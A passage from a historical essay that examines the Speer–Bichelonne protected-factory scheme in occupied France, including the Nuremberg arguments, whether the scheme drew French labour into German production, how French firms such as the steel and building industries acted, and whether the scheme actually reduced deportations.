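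Flächsner answered in his closing speech on 23 July by treating deportation and forced labour as separate matters. He argued that protected factories had reduced deportation and had not made the forced labour illegal. He reasoned that French law had imposed compulsory labour, and that if the French government had the right to do that, Germany could lawfully place orders with the factories that employed the workers. This argument could not cover Belgium or the Netherlands, whose governments had fled. He also said that only the result counted, not whether Speer had acted from expediency or principle.

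Flächsner also argued that the factories had mostly not made weapons. He cited one of Sauckel's officials, who had found that 20 per cent of the output of protected industries, and over 40 per cent in consumer goods, went to the French economy. He argued that the Germans would hardly have left weapons in French hands. But these figures mean that most of the output went elsewhere, and Flächsner's list of what Speer had moved to the West included "high priority armament parts" as well as civilian goods.

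Even if every protected factory had made only civilian goods such as shoes, the Hague Convention of 1907 would still have been a problem for Speer. It allowed an occupier to demand services from the inhabitants only for the needs of its army of occupation. The prosecution concluded that Germany could not make people work for its general economic needs. Clothing for civilians in Hamburg had even less to do with the needs of German troops in France than shells did.

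In its judgment that autumn, the tribunal called "blocked industries", its name for protected factories, "somewhat less inhumane than deportation to Germany" but still illegal. It also said they had played only a small part in the forced labour programme as a whole. The judges were considering all of occupied Europe, including the Soviet territories, from which Speer had kept requesting workers, and the scheme looked much larger in France alone.

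The tribunal agreed with the scheme's defenders that a worker was better off in a protected factory than in Germany, but it did not accept that this made the system lawful. The judges convicted Speer of war crimes and crimes against humanity and sentenced him to twenty years in prison. They recognised that his blocked industries had kept many workers in their homes, and counted this among the few mitigating factors.

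## The case that protection served to draw labour into German production

The view that the exemption was itself a tool of exploitation rests largely on what German officials told one another while the scheme was running. One of Speer's officials defended the protected factories to Sauckel, who wanted the same workers for Germany, as a way of drawing in labour. Speer described the factories at Nuremberg two years later, when he faced a possible death sentence.

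### The suction pump

The shorthand minutes of the Central Planning Board (1944) date the exchange to 1 March, at a conference on labour supply. Speer was absent, but Sauckel attended, as did Field Marshal Erhard Milch of the air force, a board member. In the extracts that the Nuernberg Military Tribunal published, Speer's official first defends the plan to free German workers by moving production to France. Arms plants lacked managers and supervisors. He thought only Germans would do for these posts, even Germans with no great technical skill, so deporting more Frenchmen could not have filled them.

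The official then told Sauckel how the S-plants originated. Speer had asked Bichelonne whether he could find the labour for such a large transfer of work. Bichelonne said he could, provided people weren't "running away into the woods" for fear of deportation, and the idea of protection came out of that conversation. Sauckel had complained that the plants worked like a suction pump, and the official agreed: "That is just what they were meant to do." They were supposed to draw in labour until they were full and could work for Germany. He also warned Sauckel not to undermine the plants, because Speer had signed a solemn promise.

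The speaker was probably Hans Kehrl, who had attended the first Berlin meeting with Speer. He calls Speer "my Minister", and a trial volume in Legal Tools, a database of documents on international criminal law, lists Kehrl as head of the board's planning office. The judgment of the main Nuremberg tribunal, reproduced on the French history website PHDN, also names a "Koehrl" as the Speer representative who argued with Sauckel about France that day. Kehrl said that a great many Frenchmen had gone to Germany voluntarily. Sauckel replied that of five million workers who had arrived in Germany, not even 200,000 were volunteers. Kehrl suggested setting aside for the moment "whether or not some slight pressure was used", since formally they had volunteered, as had any man who took a job in a protected factory to escape a summons.

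Kehrl stressed what Germany gained from the plants because there was no point in telling Sauckel that the scheme kept French families together. Speer likewise stressed protection when he was on trial over deportation. But Speer had set out the same aim as Kehrl two months earlier, in a note that was not meant for Sauckel or for any court.

### Hitler's conference of January 1944

The note, dated 6 January, appears in the Nuernberg Military Tribunal's *Extract from Fuehrer Conference of 1-4 January 1944* and has Kehrl's name in the margin. Speer had told Hitler that the main thing was to exploit French industry more fully for Germany, which would mean placing about a million more workers in French industry. Sauckel thought bringing workers to Germany came first.

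Hitler considered moving production to France extremely important, if only because it might raise iron output, but he did not believe Germany could do without more French workers. He proposed designating protected works in France and so inducing the French to work in them "just through the pressure of allocation of labor for Germany". Speer had reported to him on the agreement the previous September, but still had to tell him that such works already existed. Hitler repeated how important they were and said that Germany had to create long-term confidence in them.

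Hitler therefore saw the draft and the exemption as parts of one policy, in which the draft supplied the pressure. Speer later called the decision a useless compromise, but his note records no objection to the pressure. He did worry that unless it was settled who would hold police powers in France, Germany would lose prestige and the allocation of French labour would become disorderly. He also had Kehrl prepare a claim to such powers for guarding French factories against "terror bands", meaning the Resistance. According to a record on PHDN, Hitler opened a meeting on labour with Speer, Sauckel, Milch and others by asking how many workers the German war economy needed. Sauckel left the meeting with his new quota.

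The January note and the March minutes are not independent, since Kehrl had probably read the note before he made the remarks recorded in the minutes. Both survive in print. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal lists the minutes among the defence documents at Milch's trial, and the note was also a defence exhibit. Milch's lawyers presumably wanted to show that Speer's side had preferred to leave Frenchmen in France. It had preferred this because, according to the documents, Speer and Kehrl expected to get more work out of them there.

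### How the threat and the exemption worked together

In the autumn of 1943, a fitter in an unprotected French workshop could be called up to meet Sauckel's next quota, while a plant across town might be exempted by Speer's ministry because most of its output went to Germany. Even if the fitter would rather not work for Germany at all, that plant was the safest place for him within the law, so he had a reason to move there without being ordered to. Metalworkers still needed an inspector's permission to leave their jobs, so the move was easier for a man who already had a summons, or who was in hiding and had no job to resign from.

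When a fitter leaves an unprotected workshop for a protected factory, his employer loses a skilled man without any levy, and others may follow. The employer cannot offer them safety from the draft unless he has a certificate of his own, and for that he generally needs German orders. Once he has both, he can keep his staff and recruit from workshops that are still unprotected. Their owners must then choose between seeking German orders and risking the loss of more workers.

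Protecting some workers also raises the risk of being drafted for the rest. Suppose a district has N eligible workers, a share p of them in protected plants, and has to supply Q men. If officials fill the whole quota, the risk for each unprotected worker is Q ÷ (N × (1 − p)). Compared with a district where no one is protected, that risk is twice as high when half the workers are protected and four times as high when three-quarters are. By late 1943 officials often missed their quotas, so the real increase was smaller, but a worker choosing between two jobs could not count on a shortfall.

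Employers had a second reason to want German orders: firms with German customers got priority for raw materials and energy. The historian Arne Radtke-Delacor, in *Die »gelenkte Wirtschaft« in Frankreich* ("The 'managed economy' in France"), counts the central office that allocated materials among the occupiers' most important instruments of exploitation. A firm that turned down German work could run short of coal and steel as well as men. The exemption was valuable only while people feared being drafted by Sauckel, but the pressure over supplies would have continued even if the draft had stopped.

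Germany gained most when a protected factory hired a man who had been in hiding, because he had contributed nothing to German production before. It also gained when the man came from a workshop serving French customers, at the expense of those customers. But if he would otherwise have gone to Germany, the new job only changed where he worked.

### An invented example

A hypothetical plant has 1,000 workers and makes goods for French customers. It expects to lose 200 workers to the draft, and a protected factory nearby is hiring and would attract another 150. If the plant accepts enough German orders to gain protection, it keeps all 1,000 workers and can hire 50 more from elsewhere.

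| | Refuses, with no protected plant nearby | Refuses, with a protected neighbour hiring | Accepts German orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lost to the neighbour | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Lost to the draft | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Hired from elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Workers at the end | 800 | 650 | 1,050 |

If 150 men leave for the neighbour, the plant that refuses loses 350 workers instead of 200. Those who stay also face a greater risk, because officials must draft 200 men from the remaining 850, which raises each man's chance of going to Germany from 20 per cent to about 24. If officials settled for a fifth of those who remained, the plant would finish with 680 workers, still far fewer than if it had accepted.

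Germany gets more labour if the manager accepts protection. Suppose a protected plant spends 70 per cent of its labour on German orders. If the manager accepts, his original 1,000 workers give Germany the equivalent of 700. If he refuses, Germany gets the 200 men it has deported and 70 per cent of the work of the 150 who moved to a neighbouring protected plant, or the equivalent of 305 workers in all.

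The result changes if the plant was already sending 70 per cent of its output to Germany. Without protection, and ignoring the neighbour, Germany would have the 200 deported men and 70 per cent of the work of the remaining 800, equivalent to 760 men. With protection it would have the equivalent of only 700. Exempting an existing supplier therefore reduces the labour Germany gets, provided the draft works.

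By the autumn of 1943 the draft often failed to deliver the men it called up. If it drives 200 men out of the plant and fewer than 140 of them reach Germany, Germany gains more by protecting the plant. The worse the draft performed, the less Germany gave up by exempting its suppliers. In Savoie, according to de Taillac's figures, nearly two men failed to turn up for every one who left. At that rate only about 68 of the 200 would arrive, and Germany's total would fall to 628. Savoie was a lenient place, but the calculation shows why Bichelonne's remark about the woods would have impressed Speer.

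### A real rivalry

Speer and Sauckel did not have to cooperate for protection to draw workers into German production. Sauckel threatened French workers because he had a quota to meet, and Speer exempted them because he wanted goods. A worker who moved into a protected factory was responding to both the threat and the exemption. Sauckel's anger at the March meeting is good evidence that the rivalry between the two men was real, but that rivalry does not weaken the argument.

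Neither Speer nor Sauckel kept strictly to his own side. On 4 January 1943 Speer telephoned from Hitler's headquarters to pass on a decision that recruiters need no longer give Frenchmen special consideration and could proceed with vigour and "sharpened measures". The prosecution read out that wording at Nuremberg in December 1945, in a speech also on PHDN. Speer was therefore helping to increase the pressure on French workers nine months before he offered them an escape from it. Sauckel claimed credit for part of what Speer wanted when he told the March meeting that he had made agreements with the French government to supply workers to plants in France, including those that had taken over German production.

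The two policies could still damage each other. A certificate would have been worthless if Sauckel had been free to raid protected factories, and workers would have had much less reason to seek out a protected plant if everyone had believed the French officials who said that nobody had to go to Germany any more. The arrangement needed a draft that people feared and an exemption they trusted, and Hitler asked for both in January 1944.

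Radtke-Delacor quotes the historian Czesław Madajczyk's view that the Nazi leadership accepted differences between its occupation administrations because they hid its real intentions and so protected its interests. But Radtke-Delacor also shows that Speer's armaments staff and the Military Commander's economic section were less efficient because both managed French industry, and that outsiders could play one off against the other. Early in 1944 Berlin considered merging the German economic offices in France, and dropped the idea only because of the threat of an Allied invasion. Its interest in a merger suggests that the divided authority was not a deliberate trick.

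### Production in France as the main German strategy

In *Produire pour le Reich* ("Producing for the Reich"), Radtke-Delacor (2001) identifies three ways the Germans exploited occupied France. They plundered it, revived its industry so that it would yield more over time, and hunted down its people for forced labour elsewhere. He considers the revival of industry the main strategy throughout the Occupation, except at the beginning and the end and in 1942–43. On this reading, Speer's agreement with Bichelonne returned Germany to its usual policy after a year in which deportation had come first.

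Protection also suited an occupier with very few officials. The Military Commander began with about 1,500 administrators for three-fifths of France and more than 20 million people. By the summer of 1944 he had 1,180 for almost the whole country. Radtke-Delacor argues that the Germans therefore left as many unpopular tasks as possible to the French state. Michel wrote in a Berlin newspaper in April 1942 that this system saved German specialists and made the French government answerable to its own people for harsh measures. The protected factories followed the same pattern, since the French ministry proposed the plants and employers applied for the certificates. The Germans did not have to find the workers who moved to these plants.

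Radtke-Delacor calls this collaboration a one-way street. Hermann Göring, who directed Germany's Four-Year Plan, said in August 1942 that he would call it collaboration if the French voluntarily handed over goods until they had nothing left to give. Radtke-Delacor writes that by then the Germans talked only of concessions that benefited their own war economy. Protected status gave the French something they badly wanted, but it fits that description because the workers Germany agreed to leave in France were there to fill German orders.

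### How much Bichelonne understood

If Kehrl's account is right, Bichelonne himself pointed out that fear of deportation was keeping workers out of French factories. Historians disagree about whether he understood how Germany would use protection from deportation.

Members of the Vichy government portrayed Bichelonne in their memoirs as a technical genius with no political sense. The economist Alfred Sauvy thought a love of technique and order had carried Bichelonne away, and compared his case to *The Bridge on the River Kwai*, in which a British prisoner of war becomes so absorbed in building a good bridge that he forgets it is for the enemy. Some later historians accepted this picture. Henry Rousso suggested that without the Occupation, Bichelonne would probably have helped modernise France after the war.

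Radtke-Delacor disagrees. He points out that many technocrats abandoned Vichy when the war turned against Germany in the winter of 1942–43, while Bichelonne stayed to the end. Bichelonne was hostile to communism and parliamentary democracy, and believed that only an authoritarian state could run the planned economy he wanted. In 1942 he wrote in a German economic journal that France's new institutions would be valuable in building "a true European economy". That December he was the only minister to accompany Laval to see Hitler, and a few months later a diarist in Vichy heard that Bichelonne wanted to head the government. Alan Milward had reached a similar conclusion in *The New Order and the French Economy* (1970). According to Radtke-Delacor, Milward thought Bichelonne continued deliberately in 1943 and 1944, convinced that France could save itself only by working with Germany.

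Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The story about Bichelonne's ambitions is gossip. Radtke-Delacor relies partly on the German embassy in Paris, which reported in December 1942 that Bichelonne saw France's problems with complete clarity and sincerely supported Laval's policy. But Radtke-Delacor also says the embassy took a more idealistic view of collaboration than the army did, so it may have been too ready to believe that Bichelonne was sincere.

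Even so, Bichelonne's conduct fits a convinced partner better than a man absorbed only in technical detail. He pressed his offer on the Germans, defied Laval and spoke of a single Franco-German production programme. But he also fought for small workshops and filled the lists with firms that mattered mainly to France. He seems to have believed that French industry could serve Germany and come out stronger, with its workers still at home. That was politically naive in its own way, given what Göring had said about collaboration a year earlier. Radtke-Delacor himself calls the hope of an equal partnership an illusion. Bichelonne could have understood that the factories would work for Germany and still have been wrong about what France would get in return.

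### Whether the pump worked

The best objection to this case is that intending to exploit labour does not prove success. Kehrl told Sauckel what the plants were for, but a factory can fill with workers and still produce little. Kehrl's forecasts were certainly too hopeful. He expected new hydroelectric stations to increase France's power supply by 25 per cent by mid-1944, but by May there was not enough electricity for all the protected factories.

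Employers had good reason to keep men they could not use, because a certificate covered a worker whether or not he had enough to do. The 70 per cent rule applied to the share of output that went to Germany, so a plant could meet it while producing very little. Managers did have to finish their programmes on time, but they could plausibly blame delays on power cuts. If the plant in the invented example had electricity and materials for only 400 of its 1,000 workers, Germany would get the equivalent of 280 workers, fewer than the 305 it would have had if the manager had refused.

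The S-2 class is hard to explain if protection was meant to fill the plants, because that class gave new recruits no protection. It may have been a concession to Sauckel, or the plants may already have been taking in more people than the Germans thought useful.

Critics of the scheme can fairly argue on moral grounds that it was exploitative even if it was inefficient. The Germans threatened people with deportation and then offered to spare those who worked for them at home, which was coercive however many springs or blankets the workers made. Lawrence made a similar point to Speer's lawyer. But this coercion doesn't establish that protection increased German production, which was what Speer wanted and what Kehrl was defending.

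At the March meeting, nearly five months after Speer's letter took effect, an official named Timm who worked for Sauckel asked what would happen if the offices demanding labour found that French plants had more skilled workers than anyone could justify. According to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal extracts, Milch answered that they should discuss it later with Speer, who would first need a survey of what his agreements had achieved.

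## The case that firms followed their business interests

A third view of the protected factories is that ordinary business interests explain most of what firms did. On this view, employers opposed the labour draft because it took their staff, and welcomed German orders because they kept the business going. Timm suspected French employers of keeping more skilled men than they needed. If he was right, they were not doing it to help Germany, and they may have wanted to keep a trained workforce together through a bad year, as any manager might, rather than to protect the men.

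Steel is a good industry in which to test this view because a record survives of what steelmakers told one another at the time.

### The steel committee and its minutes

The steel industry's organisation committee (*Comité d'organisation de la sidérurgie*, CORSID) ran the industry from late 1940. Brunet (2014), in *The new industrial order*, follows it from the fall of France to the post-war reforms. He argues that Vichy created the organisation committees largely to ease economic collaboration with Germany, and that their managers willingly oversaw production for the Reich as long as steel firms gained by it.

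CORSID's four original members came from big steel companies, though not from the three biggest. The most active was Léon Daum, who had nearly become minister for industry in July 1940. *Daum Leon*, an entry in the Italian reference work DIZIE, describes him as neither an ideological collaborator nor a resister. He had learned the steel trade while his company rebuilt its steelworks at Homécourt, in Lorraine, and had been through the labour conflicts of 1936.

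The organisation committees' own archives seem to have disappeared in the 1970s. But the steel company Marine et Homécourt kept minutes of one regional group, which Daum chaired. The other founding members of CORSID came to nearly every meeting and discussed the whole industry.

These minutes date from the Occupation, so nobody at the meetings was preparing a defence for a post-war court. But an official from the Ministry of Industrial Production attended, and a steelmaker who wanted to save his men out of pity, or to harm the German war effort, would have been foolish to say so in front of him and would have talked about output instead. The minutes may therefore make the industrialists look more single-minded about business than they were.

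### CORSID from 1941 to 1944

In the spring of 1941 the steelworks had too little to do. The average working week fell to 30 hours in May and June and to less than 29 in July. On 18 March Daum repeated his earlier advice to keep the workers busy. The minutes that record this advice also mention work at Lorient, on the Breton coast, almost certainly on the submarine base that the Organisation Todt was building there.

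Daum's advice came more than a year before Vichy drafted anyone for Germany. In 1941 a steelworks could lose men to a building site in Brittany or to a voluntary contract in Germany, but not to a draft. If employers had wanted to keep workers mainly for the workers' safety, we would expect them to have started worrying about it in 1942. The earlier date of Daum's advice is some of the best evidence that business came first.

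CORSID also prepared early for German customers. In August 1941 it asked each steelworks how many copies of a French–German list of technical terms it wanted.

Once the relève and the law of September 1942 began to take steelworkers, the committee tried hard to obstruct their removal. The ministry's director for steel, an industrialist named Coqueugnot, at first supported it. His health was failing, and Robert Baboin, a former professor, replaced him. Around the time of the committee's meeting on 16 February 1943, the day Vichy created the STO, the ministry's representative stopped supporting the industrialists on this question. Baboin's background may have contributed, but Laval's support for the STO probably mattered more. The industrialists were now working against their own government's labour policy while still carrying out its production policy.

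The Speer–Bichelonne agreement offered steelmakers German orders without the departure of their workers to Germany, and they welcomed the chance to produce more. On 28 April 1944, the industry was still issuing notices about steel plate made to German specifications. CORSID, the industry's organising committee, met again on 13 June, a week after the Allies landed in Normandy.

All this fits Brunet's explanation that steelmakers cooperated as long as it was profitable. On that reading, they were neither resisting nor collaborating politically. But on labour, the committee rarely had to choose between its workers' interests and the industry's, because keeping the men in France served both. A case in which protecting workers harmed a firm's business would be a harder test of Brunet's explanation.

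Gnome et Rhône faced something like that choice when men on its October 1942 list refused to sign. According to de Taillac, a notice told the staff that the Germans, "in agreement with the management", might replace the refusers with men whom doctors had already found unfit, and whom a second medical examination would declare fit. At Terrot, a company in Burgundy whose workers also refused to leave, French officials persuaded the management to put together a team for a firm in Germany, and the management asked for more time. Neither company was willing to defend its workers whatever the risk. But both were dealing with an occupier who could send in police, so their conduct is better evidence of how much employers would risk than of what they wanted.

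### What a firm could save

In *Collaboration in wartime France, 1940–1944*, Lemmes (2008) examined firms' motives through the construction industry, which did up to half, by volume, of French industry's work for Germany. He found that motives usually overlapped, and that an employer could want to protect his workers for both humanitarian and practical reasons. Skilled men were scarce, and a builder or engineering firm that lost them might be unable to complete an order even if it had the materials.

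Keeping their machines mattered almost as much to firms, because the Germans could confiscate equipment from a company that refused to work for them. This risk lasted until the end of the Occupation. German orders also gave firms access to scarce raw materials. The Germans paid well, and for many products they were the only buyer.

Employers also wanted calm in the workshop. In 1936 a wave of strikes had shaken their authority, and the left-wing Popular Front government had passed new social legislation. Lemmes describes a desire for revenge among employers, many of whom were glad when Vichy suppressed the workers' movement. They did not want strikes to start again over a list of workers to be sent to Germany, as had happened at Oullins. A notice that the plant was protected removed that cause of unrest.

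Firms also had to consider the market after the war. In 1941 an employer might have expected to compete in a Europe run by Germany, which was a reason to build connections with German firms. By 1943 he had to allow for an Allied victory. The historian Richard Vinen argues, from his work on the coal industry's organisation committee, that businesses were already assuming the Allies would win when Vichy introduced the STO. After an Allied victory, firms would need their staff and machines for reconstruction, and a record of eagerness to serve Germany would be a liability.

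Protected status suited a firm whichever side won. It brought German business while Germany remained in control, and the firm would still have its workers when the Germans left. This may explain why so many firms wanted certificates in the winter of 1943–44, when a company planning for a German Europe had reason to reconsider.

The Forges d'Audincourt, a sheet-metal works in eastern France, shows how quickly a firm could lose these advantages. Allied bombing badly disrupted its production in July 1943, leaving less work for its men and making more of them vulnerable to the STO. By 1944 it had 650 workers, down from 1,150 at the start of the war.

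### How two decisions became one

Builders faced a similar bargain a year before the Speer–Bichelonne agreement. In August and September 1942 the Germans wanted to bring French public-works companies into their construction programme and needed a list of suitable firms in the occupied zone and their capabilities. The builders' organisation committee arranged the list after the German plenipotentiary for construction guaranteed that Germany would not requisition the firms or their staff for work in the Reich. A similar procedure followed in the southern zone in spring 1943.

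A builder on that list was offering his capacity to Germany and had a German promise that his crews could stay in France, so he did not have to decide whether he cared more about working for Germany or keeping his crews. German projects made up about half the construction industry's turnover in 1942 and 80 per cent in the first half of 1944. Over the same period, the Germans closed most French building sites, which left builders with less other work.

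German contractors often shared their French subcontractors' interest in keeping workers. According to Lemmes, German building firms sometimes intervened to stop German authorities from requisitioning a French subcontractor's workers, because the firms needed the job finished on time to win further orders.

From October 1943, the 70 per cent rule made protection depend on German orders. An employer might fill his workshop with those orders to save his men from being sent to Germany, but one who wanted only the profit would keep his men in France too. The two would look alike from the outside, and often in the company's own correspondence.

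### What historians call it

Historians have argued about what to call this conduct, partly because so few of them had seen company records. Joly (2005), in *Les archives des entreprises sous l'Occupation*, points out that two very different general accounts of French employers in the war made little use of these records. Annie Lacroix-Riz, a Marxist historian, said that employers had systematically destroyed or removed their papers. The business journalists Renaud de Rochebrune and Jean-Claude Hazera were regularly refused access, with the oil company Total a rare exception.

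Joly thinks the usual pessimism about company archives is out of date, since many survive in public collections, cellars and attics. But a historian given access as a favour may censor himself to avoid upsetting the company, or may be unable to publish work it dislikes. Accounts based on company files therefore have a bias to allow for, and so do those based on ministry and German files, which show employers mostly when they were dealing with the authorities.

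Rochebrune and Hazera argue that a "managerial logic" guided employers and far outweighed the patriotic "logic of the citizen". Proving this requires cases in which the two conflicted and employers chose business. Some date from the early years. Builders could still find French orders until 1942, especially in the south, so those who worked for the Germans were not doing so to survive. The protected factories of 1943–44 are less useful as evidence, because by then a patriotic employer also had a reason to want a certificate.

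Philippe Burrin prefers the word "accommodation" for a wide range of conduct between collaboration and resistance, including work for Germany that protected a factory. The word fits if the employer was adjusting to conditions he had not chosen. But it covers both a manager who took one order to avoid bankruptcy and one who used the Occupation to expand. Pierre Laborie raises the opposite objection in a passage that de Taillac quotes, asking whether the word is neutral when the balance of power was so unequal that people were obliged to adapt. François Marcot has proposed "forced adaptation" for the least a firm had to do to survive, but using the term requires deciding what that minimum was, and Lemmes doubts that anyone can do so in general.

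Lemmes keeps the word "collaboration" but applies it only to cooperation with the occupier that was at least partly chosen, which means the firm must have had alternatives. French historians often divide business collaboration into three kinds by motive: political conviction, profit and survival. Lemmes finds conviction rare and the line between profit and survival hard to draw, since a firm that never makes a profit doesn't survive.

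He does show that builders had choices. Firms with skills the Germans valued could turn down offers without major consequences, and no firm had to take on work in the Reich. The public-works companies Fougerolle and Hersent accepted few German orders and survived, but with much less business. That loss of business complicates the argument, because refusing orders was more realistic for a firm's owners than for its workers. A company could survive a few years with little work, but from the autumn of 1942 a worker without enough to do might soon be sent to Germany.

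Lacroix-Riz makes the strongest accusation, that big business actively sought collaboration. Her *Les comités d'organisation et l'Allemagne* (2004) uses French and German files to show that Michel's office approved the heads of the organisation committees and occasionally rejected one. In September 1941 François Lehideux, a minister who had directed the car industry's committee, publicly praised Germany's economic organisation as a model, though he was speaking at a Franco-German congress, where some flattery would be expected. A remark by Baron Petiet, the same committee's president, supports her case better. Over dinner on 28 July 1940, weeks after the armistice, he told the interior minister that France's economic problem now had to be seen in a European framework rather than a French one.

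*Les elites francaises et la collaboration economique* (2020) likewise finds that a business "strategy" took shape between the summer and autumn of 1940. It ranks joint undertakings from simple orders, through sales of French assets elsewhere in occupied Europe, to companies with both French and German capital. An employer could keep his fitters without selling a foreign subsidiary or taking a German partner, so these sales and partnerships do point to ambition.

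But most of this evidence concerns the leaders of large firms at a time when Germany seemed to have won. France had 3.5 million businesses in 1938, counting shops and tradesmen, and many of the plants that gained protection in 1944 were small. To extend her explanation to these plants, Lacroix-Riz would need to show that their owners wanted a partnership with Germany when it was losing. Despite their different conclusions, she and Brunet both connect the creation of the committees with collaboration, and they differ mainly over what the industrialists wanted. For the protected factories, "managerial logic" seems the better description, though Lemmes's question about alternatives is a check on using it as an excuse.

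### Who asked for protected status

Some firms asked for protected status, some accepted it when it came, and others may have had little say.

The Valentine varnish company clearly wanted more protection than it had, since it used one works' certificate to cover a second. The manufacturer who asked the ministry about S-1 and S-2 was presumably trying to find out how many of his men were protected.

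When the Germans demanded the list of textile factories in a single evening, the French cannot have had time to consult every owner, and some owners probably learned of their new status from the recorded letter. They then accepted it by posting the notice and filling the orders. Jehle's complaint that the French lists included closed factories also suggests that some factories were listed without applying, since a closed factory is unlikely to have sought protection.

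Cases in which protected status was imposed on a firm are the hardest to document. German officials selected some engineering firms on their own initiative, and some of these firms may never have asked for the status. An owner might have worried about sabotage, but he had little reason to refuse an exemption that kept his staff from being sent to work in Germany.

Evidence of German control over a company is easier to find, but that is a separate issue. Lessmann (1990), in *Industriebeziehungen zwischen Deutschland und Frankreich während der deutschen Besatzung 1940-1944*, quotes a Volkswagen memorandum of March 1943 recording that Speer had given Volkswagen technical control of Peugeot. The memorandum predates protected factories by six months. A firm in this position could have German production imposed on it and still be eager for the certificate later.

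### Willing suppliers

The term "willing supplier" leaves motives aside and describes only what a firm did. A willing supplier seeks, keeps or extends orders from the controlling power beyond what direct orders compel. Lemmes's builders show how the term works in practice:

| Firm | How its German work began | What it did later | Willing supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New "mushroom" firms | Founders set them up to profit from German projects | Some had no machines and only hired out workers | Yes |
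| Sainrapt et Brice | In 1941, apparently in part under threat of losing its equipment | Took on work in Germany and formed partnerships with German companies | Yes |
| Campenon Bernard | Stayed on harbour works at Brest under threat of requisition | Became a partner of the German builder Julius Berger at Bordeaux | Not at first, but later |
| Fougerolle and Hersent | Took few German orders | Survived with much less business | No |

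Campenon Bernard is the most instructive case because its position changed. It stayed at Brest under threat, and French naval officials encouraged it to stay because they wanted it to save its equipment and staff. By the time it partnered with Berger, the Germans were short of building capacity and the company could bargain. The two firms had already worked together between the wars, which probably made the partnership easier. Lemmes thinks that firms generally found it harder and harder to leave the German building programme once they were part of it.

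The term's weakness is the word "willing". Nobody ordered employers to apply for protection, so an employer who took German orders to qualify for a certificate counts as a willing supplier, even if he only did it because he expected to lose a fifth of his workforce. Laborie's objection to "accommodation" applies here with more force. White goes further in *The long shadow of Vichy*, calling French economic cooperation "voluntary and sometimes enthusiastic". That description fits the founders of the mushroom firms and Louis-Pierre Brice, the head of Sainrapt et Brice, who admired German technology and tested an invention with the German navy. It is misleading for a workshop owner who had to choose between German orders and a list of workers to be sent to Germany.

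A person's willingness to supply Germany also does not show where their loyalties lay. Jacques Foccart, later a close confidant of Charles de Gaulle, was still doing business with the Organisation Todt when he began to organise a Resistance network in the autumn of 1943. Ford's French subsidiary supplied the German army until the Liberation, and the historians Horn and Imlay describe its management as balancing French, German and American demands in order to thrive.

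A certificate alone does not show that a firm was a willing supplier, since some certificates must have gone to plants that had hardly any German business but that the French ministry considered useful to France. The protected factories of 1944 therefore included some firms that had pursued German contracts for four years and others that had only been listed for protection.

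## Whether protected status stopped the deportations

Firms that held a certificate expected it to keep their workers from being deported to Germany. Speer told the Nuremberg tribunal that the scheme had achieved this across France. In his testimony, which Harvard Law School has published, he said that 80,000 to 100,000 French workers had been arriving before the protected factories existed, and only 3,000 to 4,000 a month afterwards. He referred the judges to an official French report for these numbers. But the comparison depends heavily on which months count as "before".

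### Departures month by month

Speer's higher figure can't be an average for the whole draft. By Spina's count, a little over 600,000 people had been forced to leave before August 1943, or about 60,000 a month from October 1942. At Speer's rate, the total would have been 800,000 to a million, far more than were sent to Germany under Vichy's laws in the entire war.

Speer's figure of 80,000 to 100,000 workers a month fits the first months of 1943. The second Sauckel action took about 250,000 workers in three months, and 165,000 people left in the six weeks after Vichy created the STO. Speer's total for 1943, about 400,000 workers, also roughly matches the second and third actions combined. But at his monthly rate, France would have sent that many in four or five months, so departures must have been much lower for the rest of the year.

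The third action brought in 169,000 workers between April and December. Milward put departures at about 5,000 in September 1943 and under 4,000 in October. If November and December resembled October and the two counts cover the same people, roughly 150,000 left between April and August.

| Period | Workers leaving France | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Late September to December 1942 | nearly 200,000 | about 60,000 |
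| January to March 1943 | about 250,000 | about 83,000 |
| April to August 1943 | roughly 150,000 | roughly 30,000 |
| September 1943 | about 5,000 | about 5,000 |
| October 1943 | under 4,000 | under 4,000 |
| January to June 1944 | 33,000 | 5,500 |

Speer's comparison leaves out the summer, when most of the drop took place. He and Bichelonne met in Berlin on 17 September, and he didn't sign the letter setting up the scheme until 8 October. If workers had still been leaving at 30,000 a month, about 16,000 would have gone in September before the meeting. Milward's figure for the whole month is less than a third of that, so the agreement can't have caused the drop.

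### A draft that had already failed

The labour draft had filled its quotas almost completely in March 1943 but was failing by June. According to Spina's thesis, *La France et les Français devant le service du travail obligatoire (1942-1945)*, France delivered all the men Germany demanded at least until the summer of 1943. De Taillac's figures are slightly lower, at 98 per cent of the target for the first two Sauckel actions and 91 per cent for the first three combined.

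Spina treats the agreement as a result of this failure. By the summer, he writes, Germany had used up the men it could readily take, French society had decided to stop obeying, and the Resistance had become better at sabotage. Discouraged, Vichy, the Military Commander and Speer decided that the French would be more useful working in France. Speer's testimony supports this order of events, since he set up the protected factories only after western workers had begun refusing to go, a refusal he thought might be connected with the German defeat at Stalingrad and the air raids. He also admitted that the growing Resistance had helped reduce the numbers. This admission deserves some weight because his defence depended on taking credit for the fall.

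The authorities were still trying to enforce the STO. The French prosecution at Nuremberg, in another part of the record at Harvard Law School, described circulars that denied new food and clothing cards to anyone who had dodged the STO census. In June 1943 Laval gave the regional prefects full powers, and in July France closed its university faculties to students who had defaulted. If departures fell while the penalties were getting harsher, evasion explains the fall better than leniency among senior officials.

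Milward estimated that only about a tenth of the men ordered to Germany arrived. That can't be true of the whole draft, because 600,000 departures would then imply six million call-ups, but it is more believable for the later months. In Savoie, where inspectors gave people time to disappear, 16 per cent of those selected left for Germany. However, a quarter of the Savoie men were medically unfit, so not everyone who stayed behind was an evader.

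Administrative confusion also played a part, and some of the men who failed to leave that summer may have stayed because their files were missing. In February 1943 Vichy transferred the draft from the labour inspectors to a new commissariat, which had no rules for hiring staff until 15 May. De Taillac found that in the Paris region the new service took over requests to hire or move workers only on 7 June, the day Michel was complaining at the Majestic. The inspectors and the commissariat's staff fought over the card index of workers, which both needed. Vichy replaced the commissariat in August, and on 13 September, four days before the Berlin meetings, a circular confirmed another division of the work.

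Laval's refusal to supply more workers may also have reduced deportations. A correspondent of *The Times*, quoted in the Wanganui Chronicle's *German Demands from France* (1943), reported that Sauckel wanted the 500,000 additional workers by the end of October and that every member of Laval's cabinet signed a memorandum calling this "materially and psychologically unexecutable". The story came second-hand from the French frontier, but in the March 1944 minutes reproduced in the Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*, Sauckel also dated the collapse to Laval's refusal. At the same meeting he blamed the protected factories too. He had missed his targets and may have wanted to blame others, but if his first explanation is right, deportations fell before the factories existed.

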